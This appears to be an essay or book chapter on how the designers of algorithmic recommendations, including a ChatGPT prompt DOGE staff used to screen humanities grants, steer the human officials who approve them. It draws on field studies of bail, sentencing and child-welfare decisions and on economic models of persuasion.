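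The results fit this explanation, but they don't measure blame directly. Judges may have found it easier to agree than to give a reason for disagreeing. That explanation seems weaker, because a judge could override the recommendation by saying a few words such as "flight risk" to the officer on the phone. Judges may also have respected the legislature's wishes, which is harder to dismiss. This possibility limits how far the finding extends to Ms Doyle's agency, because a recommendation that a software contractor chose may carry less weight than one in a statute.

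A brief from the American Constitution Society (2018) found that reforms in Kentucky and Virginia had little or no impact on incarceration, although the tools clearly recommended less of it. Judges also varied enormously in how closely they followed the tools. This finding and Albright's can both be true, because Albright measured whether judges set money bail. Some defendants pay it and go home, so fewer bail demands need not mean many fewer people in jail.

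In Albright's figures, the recommendation raised the share of decisions that matched it by 15 percentage points, from 31 to 46 per cent. It therefore changed about 15 decisions in every 100, even though judges still rejected it in more than half of the cases where it applied.

The approver can see the recommendation, unlike the target or the cut-off, but the alternatives that the designers left out are harder to notice. Kentucky could have recommended detention for high-risk defendants, or supervision for moderate-risk ones, but a judge on a call lasting a few minutes had little reason to consider either.

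### What a prompt asks for

A single written instruction to a language model can set the target, the cut-off and the available answers. Staff from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a White House unit created in 2025 to cut spending, wrote such an instruction to review grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH). In April 2025 the government cancelled more than 1,400 of these grants, worth over $100 million. The fullest account is the federal court ruling by McMahon (2026) in *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*.

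President Trump had ordered agencies to end support for diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) as far as the law allowed. NEH staff went through grants awarded since January 2021 and rated their connection to DEI and related subjects as low, medium, high or not applicable. Justin Fox, a DOGE staff member, then looked for more grants to cancel among those marked "not applicable". He gave ChatGPT short descriptions of the projects and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" ChatGPT had to answer in under 120 characters, beginning with yes or no. Fox submitted 1,162 descriptions this way, according to ACLS, a federation of scholarly societies and one of the plaintiffs.

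Fox did not define DEI in the prompt, so the target depended on ChatGPT's interpretation of the term. He later testified that he was unsure what that interpretation was. The words "at all" set a very low cut-off, because a project needed only a slight connection to qualify. The only available answers were yes and no, although NEH staff had used four ratings. ACLS adds that Fox marked every grant the staff had flagged as involving DEI, which removed the distinction between low and high ratings.

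ChatGPT answered yes for a history of how the plastics industry had influenced city governments. It also answered yes for a whaling museum's exhibition, because the museum had promised visitors an "inclusive" experience. A prompt asking whether a project's main purpose was to promote diversity might well have led it to answer no for both. McMahon suggests that ChatGPT may have inferred that the staff wanted reasons to cancel grants and supplied them. That is plausible, but showing it would require comparing these answers with those from a differently worded prompt.

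The government argued in court that any viewpoint discrimination was ChatGPT's doing. McMahon rejected this because DOGE had chosen the tool, written the prompt and decided what ChatGPT should look for. She also found no evidence that Fox or his colleague Nate Cavanaugh had meaningfully reviewed ChatGPT's answers. Neither Fox nor the government could name a grant that Fox had kept after disagreeing with its reasoning.

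Michael McDonald, the NEH's acting chair, had formal authority. He received a spreadsheet with a column of "DEI rationales", but nobody told him that ChatGPT had written some of them. He noticed that some rationales made little sense and emailed Fox to ask that those grants be spared, but conceded that "it's your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his request, and DOGE staff sent the cancellation letters under his name. McMahon called McDonald's signature a "fig leaf".

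The case therefore only partly fits proxy control. Mr Pratt can override his screen and pay Ms Doyle, but McDonald couldn't save a grant. The people who wrote the prompt also made the final decisions, which is a more direct form of control than steering someone else's approval.

The prompt may also have affected fewer grants than its notoriety suggests. On the day DOGE staff first met the NEH's leaders, Cavanaugh sent McDonald a list of 1,295 grants from the Biden years. McDonald testified that the aim was to start with "a clean slate". Another NEH official, Adam Wolfson, recalled that the DOGE staff later widened the search from DEI to anything that didn't fit the new administration's priorities. They spared only about 40 grants from the Biden years. If they would have cancelled nearly all the others anyway, a better prompt would have saved few of them, and ChatGPT mostly supplied justifications.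 But Fox testified that he used the ChatGPT review to find additional grants to terminate, so the prompt probably determined the outcome for some grants.

Grantees could not see any of this. The cancellation letter that McMahon reproduces cites the agency's priorities and the president's agenda but does not mention DEI or ChatGPT. The government first gave the court 27 documents, none of which contained the selection criteria. The keyword searches and the use of ChatGPT appeared in the official record only after the court ordered the government to complete it and the government added about 3,700 documents.

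On 7 May 2026 McMahon ruled that the cancellations violated the First Amendment and the guarantee of equal protection, and that DOGE had no statutory authority to make them. She permanently barred the government from enforcing them, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia. The case is now before a federal appeals court, according to *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald*, a case summary by the Constitutional Accountability Center, a legal advocacy group.

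Officials can also write an unannounced policy without a language model. *White House admits it used keywords to kill billions worth of California research grants* (Zinshteyn, 2026) reports that federal agencies have admitted using keywords about diversity, gender, vaccine hesitancy and COVID-19 to screen and end more than a thousand research grants at the University of California. Fox had also made a keyword list, which included "equality" and "melting pot". A keyword list is crude, but anyone who obtains it can check which grants it matches. A prompt with an undefined term is harder to check, because the answer also depends on the model, and a newer version may give a different answer to the same prompt.

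If Ms Doyle's agency replaced its score with a chatbot, a manager could write a prompt asking it whether each claim showed "a serious risk" of losing the home. Changing "a serious risk" to "any risk" would take a few seconds and might alter the recommendation in thousands of claims. Mr Pratt would still see only "pay" or "refuse", unless the agency showed him the prompt.

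## What human approvers change in practice

Mr Pratt can still reject the recommendation on his screen, whatever target, cut-off or prompt the agency has chosen, and many governments rely on approvers like him to do so when it is wrong. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveys 41 laws, bills, guidance papers and other documents that call for human oversight. Twenty restrict decisions that software makes alone, fourteen stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven require "meaningful" human input.

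Green concludes that the vast majority of research suggests officials can't reliably spot and correct an algorithm's mistakes, although these policies assume they can. People follow bad recommendations, reject good ones, and often can't tell the two apart. Police officers in London, for example, judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct at about three times the actual rate.

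Green also objects that oversight policies put the blame on the wrong people. Detroit police arrested a man because of a clearly wrong facial recognition match. The police chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time but blamed "sloppy" detective work. The department disciplined the detective, who had not chosen the system.

Approvers struggle to improve on an accurate tool partly because few of its recommendations are wrong. An agency usually adopts a tool because it predicts better than the staff, and then asks the same staff to catch its mistakes. Suppose the tool gives the right recommendation in 95 per cent of the agency's 10,000 hardship claims, and the caseworkers override 200 recommendations. If every override corrects a mistake, the number of wrong decisions falls from 500 to 300. If they choose overrides at random, only 10 correct a mistake and 190 create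 one, so the number rises to 680. The caseworkers reduce the number of wrong decisions only if more than half of their overrides correct a mistake, although only one recommendation in twenty is wrong.

### Automation bias and selective adherence

Automation bias can lead to two kinds of error. An approver makes an omission error by missing a problem that the system didn't flag, and a commission error by acting on the system's bad advice despite evidence against it. Mr Pratt would make a commission error if he refused a claim because the screen showed "refuse", even though the file contained an eviction notice.

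*Human supervision and decision-support systems* (Barot, 2024), a literature review from France's data protection authority, describes an experiment in which clinicians chose treatments for fictitious psychiatric patients. Clinicians who saw a machine's recommendation did about as well overall as those who didn't, and both groups did worse than the machine alone. But when the machine disagreed with a panel of experts, clinicians who saw its recommendation did worse than those who decided unaided, a difference that the overall scores don't show.

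People also reject good advice, a tendency that researchers call algorithm aversion. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared the general public with cadets at the US Military Academy. The public followed wrong advice in 9.0 per cent of trials and the cadets in 3.9 per cent, and both groups rejected correct advice more often than they followed wrong advice. The cadets' greater wariness of bad advice did not make them more willing to accept good advice. The percentages seem to be shares of all trials, so they also depend on how often the advice was wrong. If it was wrong in a fifth of trials, for example, the public followed nearly half of the wrong advice.

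It isn't clear that people defer more to machines than to other people. In another experiment that Barot describes, the quality of the advice affected doctors' diagnoses whether it was labelled "AI" or "human". Researchers have also given people a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence. Participants showed no automation bias, but they tended to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. Whether the advice came from an algorithm or a human again made no significant difference. This tendency to follow advice when it fits a stereotype is called selective adherence.

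Professional instinct can also affect which recommendations approvers accept. *'Just like I thought'*, an experiment with Dutch police officers and a mock predictive policing system, found that officers trusted and followed recommendations that matched their own judgement. Explaining the recommendations made no difference. Officers with sound instincts may therefore reject faulty recommendations, but prejudice may also lead officers to reject fair ones.

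There is less evidence about officials who work with language models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that automation bias persists with newer AI tools, and that its strength appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable the user is. In the documented case of the cancelled humanities grants, officials did not meaningfully review ChatGPT's answers. But they were looking for grants to cancel, so their failure to disagree with ChatGPT is weak evidence that they deferred to it.

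### Judges who overrule a risk score

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. A tool scored each defendant's risk of missing court or committing a new offence, and recommended release or detention. The judges departed from its recommendation in 18 per cent of cases. They overrode 12 per cent of the recommendations to release and 54 per cent of the recommendations to detain. Because the tool recommended release in about 84 per cent of cases, judges still detained defendants against its recommendation slightly more often than they released them against it.

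The study counts defendants as detained if they did not pay money bail. Some of the harsh overrides may therefore be cases in which a judge expected the defendant to pay and go home.

A judge may override the tool because she sees the risk differently, or because she is more willing to accept it. To separate skill from leniency, Angelova and colleagues compare each judge with the tool at the same release rate:

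ΔM_j = M_j − M_s(j).

M_j is the share of judge j's released defendants who then miss court or face a new arrest. M_s(j) is what that share would be if the tool released the same number of people, starting with the lowest scores. Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants and 16 of them miss court or are rearrested, a rate of 20 per cent. If only 12 of the 80 lowest-scoring defendants would have done so, the tool's rate is 15 per cent and the difference, ΔM_j, is 5 percentage points. ΔM_j would be zero for a judge who ranked defendants exactly as the tool does, even if that judge released more of them than the tool's designers recommended.

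Nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done on release. To address this, Angelova and colleagues use the fact that the court assigns judges to cases almost at random within each shift. Some judges release nearly everyone below a given score, so the misconduct rate in their cases is roughly the rate for that whole group. The researchers then extrapolate to the rate they would see if a judge released the entire group.

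On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, an increase of 15 per cent. Nearly 70 per cent of the judges made overrides no better than random, and 90 per cent did worse than the tool. The remaining 10 per cent did better than the tool. They overrode it about as often as their colleagues and for similar-looking defendants, but seem to have made better use of facts that the tool lacked. In a survey, they attached more importance to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, whereas the less accurate judges attached more to demographic factors such as race.

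The less accurate judges also overreacted to recent events. After hearing the case of someone accused of committing a serious violent offence while on pretrial release, they were much more likely to jail low-risk defendants.

A court could not simply restrict overrides to the best judges, because the estimates for individual judges are too imprecise to identify the top 10 per cent reliably.

These results support Green's view of the typical approver, but they rest on the assumption that only misconduct matters. That is reasonable in this city, where bail judges are legally required to consider only misconduct. At sentencing, judges may pursue several aims. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) examines Virginia, where courts began using risk scores in the early 2000s. A low score led to a recommendation to keep people convicted of nonviolent felonies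 out of jail or prison.

In the 2019 working version of the paper, Stevenson and Doleac report that courts followed fewer than half of these recommendations. The score still affected sentencing. Defendants just on the lenient side of the cut-off were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison than those just on the other side, and their sentences were about 23 per cent shorter. But the tool did not detectably reduce incarceration or improve public safety.

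One reason is that judges were lenient with young defendants, who tend to get high scores because of their age. If judges had followed every recommendation, young defendants' chance of incarceration would have risen by 15 percentage points relative to older defendants', but it rose by only 4. Courts have long treated youth as a reason for mercy, so many of these overrides probably reflect a view about what young people deserve. Stevenson and Doleac suspect that earlier researchers mistook such decisions for prediction errors and so overestimated the benefits of algorithms. One simulation had suggested that a bail algorithm could cut crime by up to 24 per cent without jailing more people.

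Racial disparities grew in the courts that responded most to the scores, partly because judges there sentenced Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score.

### Child-welfare staff who corrected a faulty score

Green mentions one case in which staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors. At a child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate, using a score from 1 to 20. If the tool gives a child a score of 18 or more for the risk of removal from home, it labels an investigation "mandatory", though staff can still decline with a supervisor's approval. After the county introduced the tool in August 2016, a technical fault corrupted some of its inputs, so staff sometimes saw the wrong score. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, used the fault to test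 whether staff could tell when a score was wrong.

Staff investigated 66 per cent of the cases that the tool labelled mandatory, but only 57 per cent of those it labelled that way by mistake. They did better when the displayed score was too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, staff investigated almost 60 per cent of those that should have scored higher and about 30 per cent of the rest. After investigators visited, the agency offered services to more than half of the families with understated scores, compared with 15 per cent of the other families in that range.

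Staff caught many errors, but they still investigated most of the families the tool had wrongly labelled. They were also well placed to catch this kind of fault, because they could look up the correct records themselves. The bail judges' tool had no such fault, so the judges could do better than their tool only by predicting more accurately.

Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) found that Allegheny's staff also made less racially disparate decisions than the tool would have made on its own (*Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*).

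Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, went further and measured what happened to the children. In their randomised trial of 4,681 cases, teams of about five social workers met on weekday mornings to decide which reported families to investigate. For a random set of families, the teams could consult a score that predicted whether the agency would place a child in foster care within two years. They chose to consult it in at least 73 per cent of decisions.

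Children in the group with the tool had 21 per cent fewer hospital admissions for injuries than those in the control group. The teams did not investigate more families overall, or more of the children with high scores. Their notes suggest that the tool saved them some searching through family histories, so they could concentrate on how the new allegation fitted the history. Grimon and Mills estimate that the teams with the tool did better than the tool would have done alone. That estimate is less certain than the fall in admissions, because the researchers could not lawfully let the tool decide any cases alone.

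The teams in this trial saw a score without a recommendation, so they had nothing to override. Their success is therefore evidence for giving officials information, but it is less informative about asking them to approve a machine's proposal.

### Pressures on the approver

An approver with little time tends to follow the tool because that takes the least effort. Barot's review reports this pattern for very short decisions. The bail hearings that Angelova and colleagues studied generally lasted less than five minutes, and the judges had usually already decided from a written report. The child-welfare teams also decided within minutes, yet they used their tool well. Unlike Mr Pratt, who works alone, they could split the work, with one person searching the records while another took notes.

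Many agencies ask officials for a reason only when they disagree with a recommendation. Kentucky's bail judges had to give a reason, even if only a few words, to override one, and Allegheny's staff needed a supervisor's approval. *Computer Says No* (2021) notes that people who feel accountable for a decision examine it more thoroughly, which reduces automation bias. Requiring reasons only for disagreement gives staff little incentive to examine the recommendations they accept.

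The approval rule in Allegheny probably had some effect. Among cases that should have had the mandatory label, staff investigated 58 per cent before the tool arrived and 71 per cent afterwards. De-Arteaga and colleagues attribute the rise to the tool, but their figures do not separate the effect of the score from the effect of having to find a supervisor. If the agency asked Mr Pratt to record a provisional decision before he saw the recommendation, he would have to look at every file. Green cites experiments in which prompts of this kind improved people's use of algorithms.

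Approvers are usually blamed more for one kind of error than for the other. In interviews with Stevenson and Doleac, many judges said that releasing someone who reoffends has worse consequences for them than jailing someone who would not have reoffended. A recommendation can add to this imbalance. Albright describes a Milwaukee prosecutor who faced calls for removal after a man released on low bail killed someone. The calls came partly because the low bail was inconsistent with the risk assessment.

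*Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges up for re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, then soon returned to their usual practice. Misconduct rates hardly changed, so the extra scrutiny before the election altered the judges' decisions without making them noticeably more accurate.

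A tool can also protect judges from criticism when they want to be lenient. Virginia's second risk score, for sex offenders, could only be used to support longer sentences for those with high scores, yet average sentences fell. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score may have given judges political cover to be lenient, though they did not test this directly.

Performance targets can distort approval in either direction. If Mr Pratt's manager counts how many claims he closes, every override that needs a written reason lowers his total. But Green notes that some official guidance treats very frequent agreement as a sign that the process is in effect automated, which gives an agency a reason to want more overrides. Suppose the manager tells Mr Pratt to disagree with 5 per cent of the 500 recommendations he reviews. He could comply by overriding 25 at random. If the tool is right 95 per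 cent of the time, about 24 of those overrides would be mistakes.

Missing information may be the hardest problem for an approver to overcome, because he can't correct for a fact he doesn't have. Allegheny's staff had access to the call and the county's records, and they had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether staff who start with the tool will be as good at catching its errors.

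Showing the approver more about the tool does not reliably help. Allegheny's staff saw only a score. De-Arteaga and colleagues think that showing them the tool's inputs might have exposed the fault, but might also have discouraged them from checking the original records. Green cites experiments in which explanations led people to trust recommendations more, even when the recommendations were wrong. Mr Pratt would probably learn more by phoning Ms Doyle, who could tell him about her debt to her brother, than by reading a longer explanation of why she scored 57.

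### What an override rate can mean

The field studies produced very different override rates:

| Place | Recommendation | Share that approvers rejected | Study |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mid-Atlantic city | Release | 12% | Angelova and colleagues |
| Mid-Atlantic city | Detain | 54% | Angelova and colleagues |
| Allegheny County | "Mandatory" investigation | 34% | De-Arteaga and colleagues |
| Virginia | No jail or prison | More than half | Stevenson and Doleac |
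| Kentucky | No money bail | Roughly half | Albright |

A high rejection rate may mean that the tool is bad, that the approvers are stubborn, or that they have a lawful aim the tool ignores. Virginia's judges rejected many recommendations, and some of those rejections kept young people out of prison.

A low override rate is just as ambiguous. Suppose Mr Pratt overrides 10 of the 500 recommendations he receives in a year, or 2 per cent. The tool may be accurate, or he may be approving whatever appears on the screen. Someone may have changed the tool until it recommended what the caseworkers wanted, as US immigration authorities did after officers kept disagreeing with their detention tool. Or Mr Pratt may have entered the facts in a way that got him the recommendation he wanted.

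The agency could find out whether Mr Pratt is passive by comparing how he treats right and wrong recommendations. The fault in Allegheny made that comparison possible by accident, but an agency could do it deliberately by putting wrong recommendations into a set of practice claims, where no tenant would suffer. If Mr Pratt accepted 98 per cent of both the right and the wrong recommendations, he would not be checking them in any useful sense.

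The agency could also hide the recommendation from Mr Pratt on a random sample of real claims. If his decisions matched the hidden recommendations as often as the visible ones, seeing the recommendations would explain little of his agreement. If they matched much less often, the recommendations would be changing his decisions, for better or worse.

To check accuracy, the agency could ask an independent panel to decide some claims without seeing the recommendation or Mr Pratt's decision. But a panel of caseworkers might share his habits and so approve of a tool that someone had edited to suit those habits. Records of what later happened to tenants would help, but they have the same gap as the bail data. If Ms Doyle receives the supplement and keeps her home, nobody can observe whether she would have lost it without the money.

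An agency that keeps old versions of its tool can also test whether someone has moved it towards the caseworkers' preferences. It can run last year's version and this year's on the same claims and count how often each matches the caseworkers' decisions. The claims should be ones the caseworkers decided without seeing a recommendation, because seeing the new version's recommendation makes them more likely to agree with it. If the new version matches their decisions much better but predicts evictions no better, someone has probably moved the tool closer to the caseworkers' preferences without making it more accurate. The change log should then show who edited it and when.

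## How a recommendation can steer a well-informed approver

Many of the approvers in the field studies were rushed, and some overreacted to recent cases, but economic theory gives reasons to doubt that more careful approvers would remedy proxy control. A designer can steer even an approver who reads every file, knows exactly how the tool works and knows what result the designer wants.

### Why a sensible superior signs

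Aghion and Tirole based their distinction between formal and real authority on a model in which a subordinate investigates several projects and proposes one to his superior. If she has studied the projects herself and prefers another, she overrules him. If she hasn't studied them, she knows that at least one would do serious harm, but not which one. She therefore approves his proposal, although he may have picked it for his own reasons.

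Leaving aside the effort of studying projects, her expected benefit is

E × B + (1 − E) × e × α × B.

E is the chance that the approver learns enough to choose for herself, and e is the chance that the subordinate does. B is her benefit from the project she would like best, and α is the share of B that she can expect from the project he likes best. If B is 100, E is 0.2, e is 0.9 and α is 0.6, her expected benefit is 20 from the cases she has studied and 43.2 from the cases in which she signs his proposal. If she refused to sign anything she hadn't studied, she would get only the 20, so she is better off letting the subordinate's choice prevail in 72 per cent of cases.

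The less an approver with a scoring tool shares the designer's aims, the lower α is and the more reason she has to investigate for herself. But Aghion and Tirole also find that a subordinate whose aims differ sharply from his superior's does better to withhold information that would make her investigation easier. By the same reasoning, designers who disagree with caseworkers have a motive not to explain the tool to them.

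### Steering with accurate information

The superior in that model signs because she knows too little about the projects. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows that a designer can also steer someone who draws the correct conclusion from everything she learns. In its example, a prosecutor decides which forensic tests to order and what to ask expert witnesses, and must report the full results to a judge. The judge knows that 30 per cent of defendants are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to win convictions, but she still convicts 60 per cent of all defendants.

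A tool for detention decisions can work the same way. Suppose that 30 of 100 arrested people are dangerous, and that an approver detains a person only if the chance of danger is at least 50 per cent. Without a tool she can't tell the 100 people apart, so she puts the chance at 30 per cent for each and releases them all. A perfect tool would flag the 30 dangerous people for detention, and she would detain them.

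A designer who wants more detention can build a tool that flags the same 30 dangerous people and 30 harmless ones. A flagged person is then dangerous with probability 30/60, which is just high enough for the approver to detain all 60. She knows that half of the flags are wrong, but not which half. If the tool flagged one more harmless person, the probability would fall to 30/61, or about 49 per cent, and she would release everyone.

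In general, if D people are dangerous and the approver requires a probability of t, the designer can flag at most D / t people:

| Chance of danger required | Most people the designer can flag | Harmless people among them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 60 | 30 |
| 60% | 50 | 20 |
| 75% | 40 | 10 |
| 90% | 33 | 3 |

The skewed tool leaves the approver exactly as well off as she would be without it. She still makes 30 mistakes, but all of them are now detentions of harmless people instead of releases of dangerous people. An approver with a 50 per cent threshold considers these two kinds of mistake equally bad.

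She also agrees with the tool in all 100 cases, as she would if it were perfect. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that whatever a designer can achieve with an elaborate report, he can also achieve with a bare recommendation that the recipient always follows. An approver who reasons flawlessly can therefore agree with every recommendation from a tool that someone has skewed.

Giving an approver only two options can make her easier to steer. The designer gains here because the approver's decision jumps from release to detention at a single point. If the approver could instead order one day of detention for each percentage point of danger, she would order 30 days for each of 100 people without a tool, and 50 days for each of 60 people with the skewed tool. Both come to 3,000 days, so the designer would gain nothing.

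In the model, the designer fixes the rule in advance and the approver knows it. Kamenica and Gentzkow compare this to a rating agency that chooses a scoring procedure for hospitals. Software with published error rates fits this description fairly well, since it applies the same rule to every file. Kamenica and Gentzkow also prove that no other way of communicating would give the designer more influence over someone who reasons correctly, so 60 detentions is the most he can get from this approver. If she wrongly believed that every flag was accurate, he could flag all 100 people and she would detain them all. Knowing the error rates prevents this, but it doesn't help her tell which of the 60 are harmless.

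The designer loses some control if the approver suspects tampering. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* gives the example of a firm that uses a central bank's report to decide how much to invest, but can't tell whether the country's leader dictated the message. Suppose the approver thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that someone has secretly changed the tool to flag everybody. She would expect 64 flags, 30 of them for dangerous people. A flagged person would then have a 47 per cent chance of being dangerous, so she would release everyone. To get any detentions, the designer would have to cut the number of flags in the unaltered tool from 60 to 55.

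### Correcting for an approver's habits

A designer who knows how an approver reacts to recommendations can adjust them to offset the reaction. Xu and Dean (2023), in *Decision-aid or Controller*, ask how much control an algorithm can gain in this way over a human decision-maker, whom they call the judge. They assume that the algorithm knows the "ideal decision" in every case, which means ideal by the designer's standard. They also assume that the judge has no information that the algorithm lacks. Recommendations and decisions are numbers between 0 and 1, and at first the judge follows a fixed rule:

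y = g(n, x′).

Here n is the recommendation, x′ is the facts the judge considers, and y is the decision. The algorithm has full control of a case if some recommendation n makes y equal to the ideal decision.

One of their examples is a loan manager who is too cautious about good risks. He treats a reported 80 per cent chance of repayment as 67 per cent, so the algorithm reports 94 per cent to make him act as if the chance were 80, as the designer wants. In another example, a judge deciding on release before trial is more lenient with women, so the algorithm recommends 0.64 for a man and 0.27 for a woman to get a decision of 0.4 for both. A designer could defend both adjustments as corrections of a bias, but could also use the same method to introduce one.

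Control fails when the designer wants a decision that the judge will never make. If the judge never goes above 0.6 for some group, no recommendation will make him choose 0.8. But the designer can still fully control a stubborn judge if every decision the designer wants is within his range. For example, a judge who considers only harsh sentences for murder doesn't limit a designer who wants only harsh sentences for it.

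Xu and Dean prove that a designer who knows the general form of the judge's decision rule can estimate the rest from past decisions, provided the cases vary enough. In their main example, the key requirement is that the records include two people who looked identical to the judge but received different recommendations. The algorithm's recommendations could have been entirely honest while these records were collected. An agency that logs recommendations and decisions to audit its approvers may therefore also be collecting the data a designer needs to steer them.

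This changes once the approver notices the exaggeration. A loan manager who works out that 94 per cent really means 80 can apply his usual caution to the true figure, and if the designer exaggerates more, he discounts more. Xu and Dean model such a contest between an algorithm and a lenient judge. The judge ends up too lenient with almost everyone, the algorithm becomes too harsh in response, and its recommendations lose most of their information. If the judge anticipates the exaggeration from the start, and the algorithm is designed with that in mind, its recommendation gives only a range that contains the truth. The more the algorithm's objective differs from the judge's, the less precise the best available advice becomes. In the extreme case, the algorithm recommends the same thing for everybody and the judge learns nothing from it.

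Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor does better because he can't change the investigation in his favor once results start coming in. A designer who can quietly readjust the tool has a great deal of control over an unsuspecting approver, but he may have less control over a suspicious one than if he had published the tool and left it unchanged.

An approver can also undo an exaggeration only if people in different situations still get different recommendations. If a manager took ten points off every tenant's score, Mr Pratt could add them back once he found out. He can't correct the word "refuse" this way, because Ms Doyle gets the same word as a tenant at no risk of losing her home.

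Xu and Dean worry about what they call "accountability laundering", in which judges appear to have the final say and answer for the results, while a secretly manipulative algorithm achieves its designer's goals and the designer is not held accountable.

### Why approvers follow advice too often

So far the approver has cared only about getting the right result. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, add the fear of blame that Albright suspected in Kentucky's bail judges. In their model the approver chooses between a safe option, such as detention, and a risky one, such as release. Detaining a harmless person costs her c₁, and releasing a dangerous one costs her c₂. If the tool recommended detention and she released a person who turned out to be dangerous, she bears an extra cost, Δ. When the tool recommends detention, she therefore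 releases the person only if the chance of danger is no more than

c₁ / (c₁ + c₂ + Δ).

If c₁ and c₂ are both 1 and there is no extra blame, the limit is 50 per cent. If Δ is also 1, it falls to 33 per cent. She will then detain a flagged person who has a 40 per cent chance of being dangerous, although she would have released the same person without a recommendation.

In the example of the 100 arrested people, fear of blame makes the approver easier to steer, raising the number of detentions the designer can get from 60 to 90. The designer can now flag the 30 dangerous people and 60 harmless ones, because 30 out of 90 is one-third, which is enough for the approver to detain them all.

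McLaughlin and Spiess suggest two sources for the extra cost. One is institutional and affects doctors much as it does bail judges. A doctor is unlikely to be sued for ordering an unnecessary test, but harm that follows from ignoring a recommendation is likely to attract extra scrutiny. The other is psychological. People tend to feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain, and a recommendation can become the point from which they measure both. If losses count double, the result for a flagged case is the same as when Δ is 1.

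Either way, the approver follows the recommendation even when she has information that the tool lacks. McLaughlin and Spiess prove that a recommendation can then be worse than none. This can happen when the blame is heavy and the tool is much less informative than her own knowledge.

They propose several changes to the tool. It could recommend the safe option less often than its predictions alone would justify. It could offer a neutral answer such as "don't know". If it shows scores instead of recommendations, it could leave out borderline scores. These give the approver little help, and without them she can rely on what she has seen for herself without having to defy a recommendation. For an approver with no fear of blame, leaving out scores would only make decisions worse.

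These remedies assume that the designer and the approver want the same outcomes. McLaughlin and Spiess point out that when they don't, fear of blame can improve decisions from the designer's point of view, because it makes the approver follow the recommendation. A manager who wants to pay fewer hardship supplements would have little reason to add a "don't know" option.

### Designing advice for the person who receives it

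McLaughlin and Spiess's later paper, *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity* (2024), allows for approvers who have their own information and aims. Its experiment tested several kinds of advice on 1,083 people, who each made 25 imaginary hiring decisions for a chance to win a bonus. Participants knew which job each applicant wanted, but the algorithm had data only on personality type. Every engineering applicant was a good hire, compared with 60 per cent of sales applicants and 40 per cent of communications applicants.

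The "predictive" algorithm recommended whatever was right for most applicants of a given type. The "complementary" algorithm recommended whatever was right for most of the non-engineers of that type, because participants would probably hire engineers regardless of its advice. Two other versions withheld some of the advice.

| Advice | Correct decisions | Decisions against the advice |
| --- | --- | --- |
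| None | 69.5% | – |
| Predictive | 76.2% | 19.7% |
| Predictive, partly withheld | 78.8% | 23.5% |
| Complementary | 81.6% | 25.6% |
| Complementary, partly withheld | 80.1% | 28.2% |

The predictive and complementary algorithms gave different advice about only one of the five personality types, yet the complementary one led to noticeably better decisions. Participants also overrode it more often, mostly by hiring engineers, so an agency that judged the algorithms by how often people followed their advice would have picked the predictive one.

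In the experiment, withholding advice helped when the advice was purely predictive, but when the advice was already complementary, withholding it made only a small difference, which could be due to chance. The experiment doesn't test the theory about blame, because the consequences of a wrong decision were the same for participants whether or not they had followed the advice.

McLaughlin and Spiess got these results by working out where people would ignore the algorithm and focusing on the decisions it could change. They wanted more good hires, but a designer who wanted fewer people in communications could start from the same analysis.

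### What weakens the designer's control

An approver's private information can protect her, but not reliably. Suppose 30 of the 60 flagged people are harmless and 30 are dangerous. She interviews them all, and the interviews clear half of the harmless people and none of the dangerous ones, so she releases 15 people and detains 45. But a designer who expects this can flag 60 harmless people along with the 30 dangerous ones. The interviews then clear 30 harmless people, which leaves 30 harmless and 30 dangerous, and the approver again detains 60.

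The approver has now overridden the tool 30 times and looks independent, but the designer still gets as many detentions as before. Aghion and Tirole warn of the opposite error in organisations, which is to assume that a superior who seldom overrules her subordinates has little power. She may seldom overrule them because they don't propose what she would reject.

Better private information limits the designer. If the interview clears four out of five harmless people, only 14 of the 70 remain in doubt. The approver then detains at most 44 people, the same 44 she would detain without any tool.

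Competing advice can help even when it comes from a source with the same bias. Suppose a second tool also flags all 30 dangerous people and 30 harmless ones, but picks the harmless ones independently. Only about 13 harmless people would get flags from both tools. Anyone with just one flag must be harmless, so the approver detains about 43 people instead of 60. If the two tools make the same mistakes, perhaps because their designers trained them on the same data, the second adds no information.

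Disagreement about aims matters most when it raises the approver's threshold. Robertson extends the courtroom example to a loss-averse judge, who particularly dislikes convicting the innocent, and finds that the prosecutor can persuade her less. Suppose the judge values a just decision at 1, acquitting a guilty person at 0, and convicting an innocent person at −2. She then convicts only if the chance of guilt is at least 75 per cent. If the approver of detentions had the same threshold, the tool's designer could flag at most 40 people.

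A group of approvers with different standards is also harder to steer. Suppose half of them require a 50 per cent chance of danger and half require 60, and the agency assigns cases at random. If the designer flags 60 people, only the less demanding approvers will detain them, so he gets about 30 detentions. He does better to flag 50 people, whom all the approvers will detain. Personalised recommendations like those Xu and Dean describe would avoid this problem, but the agency would then give different advice about identical people depending on who was on duty.

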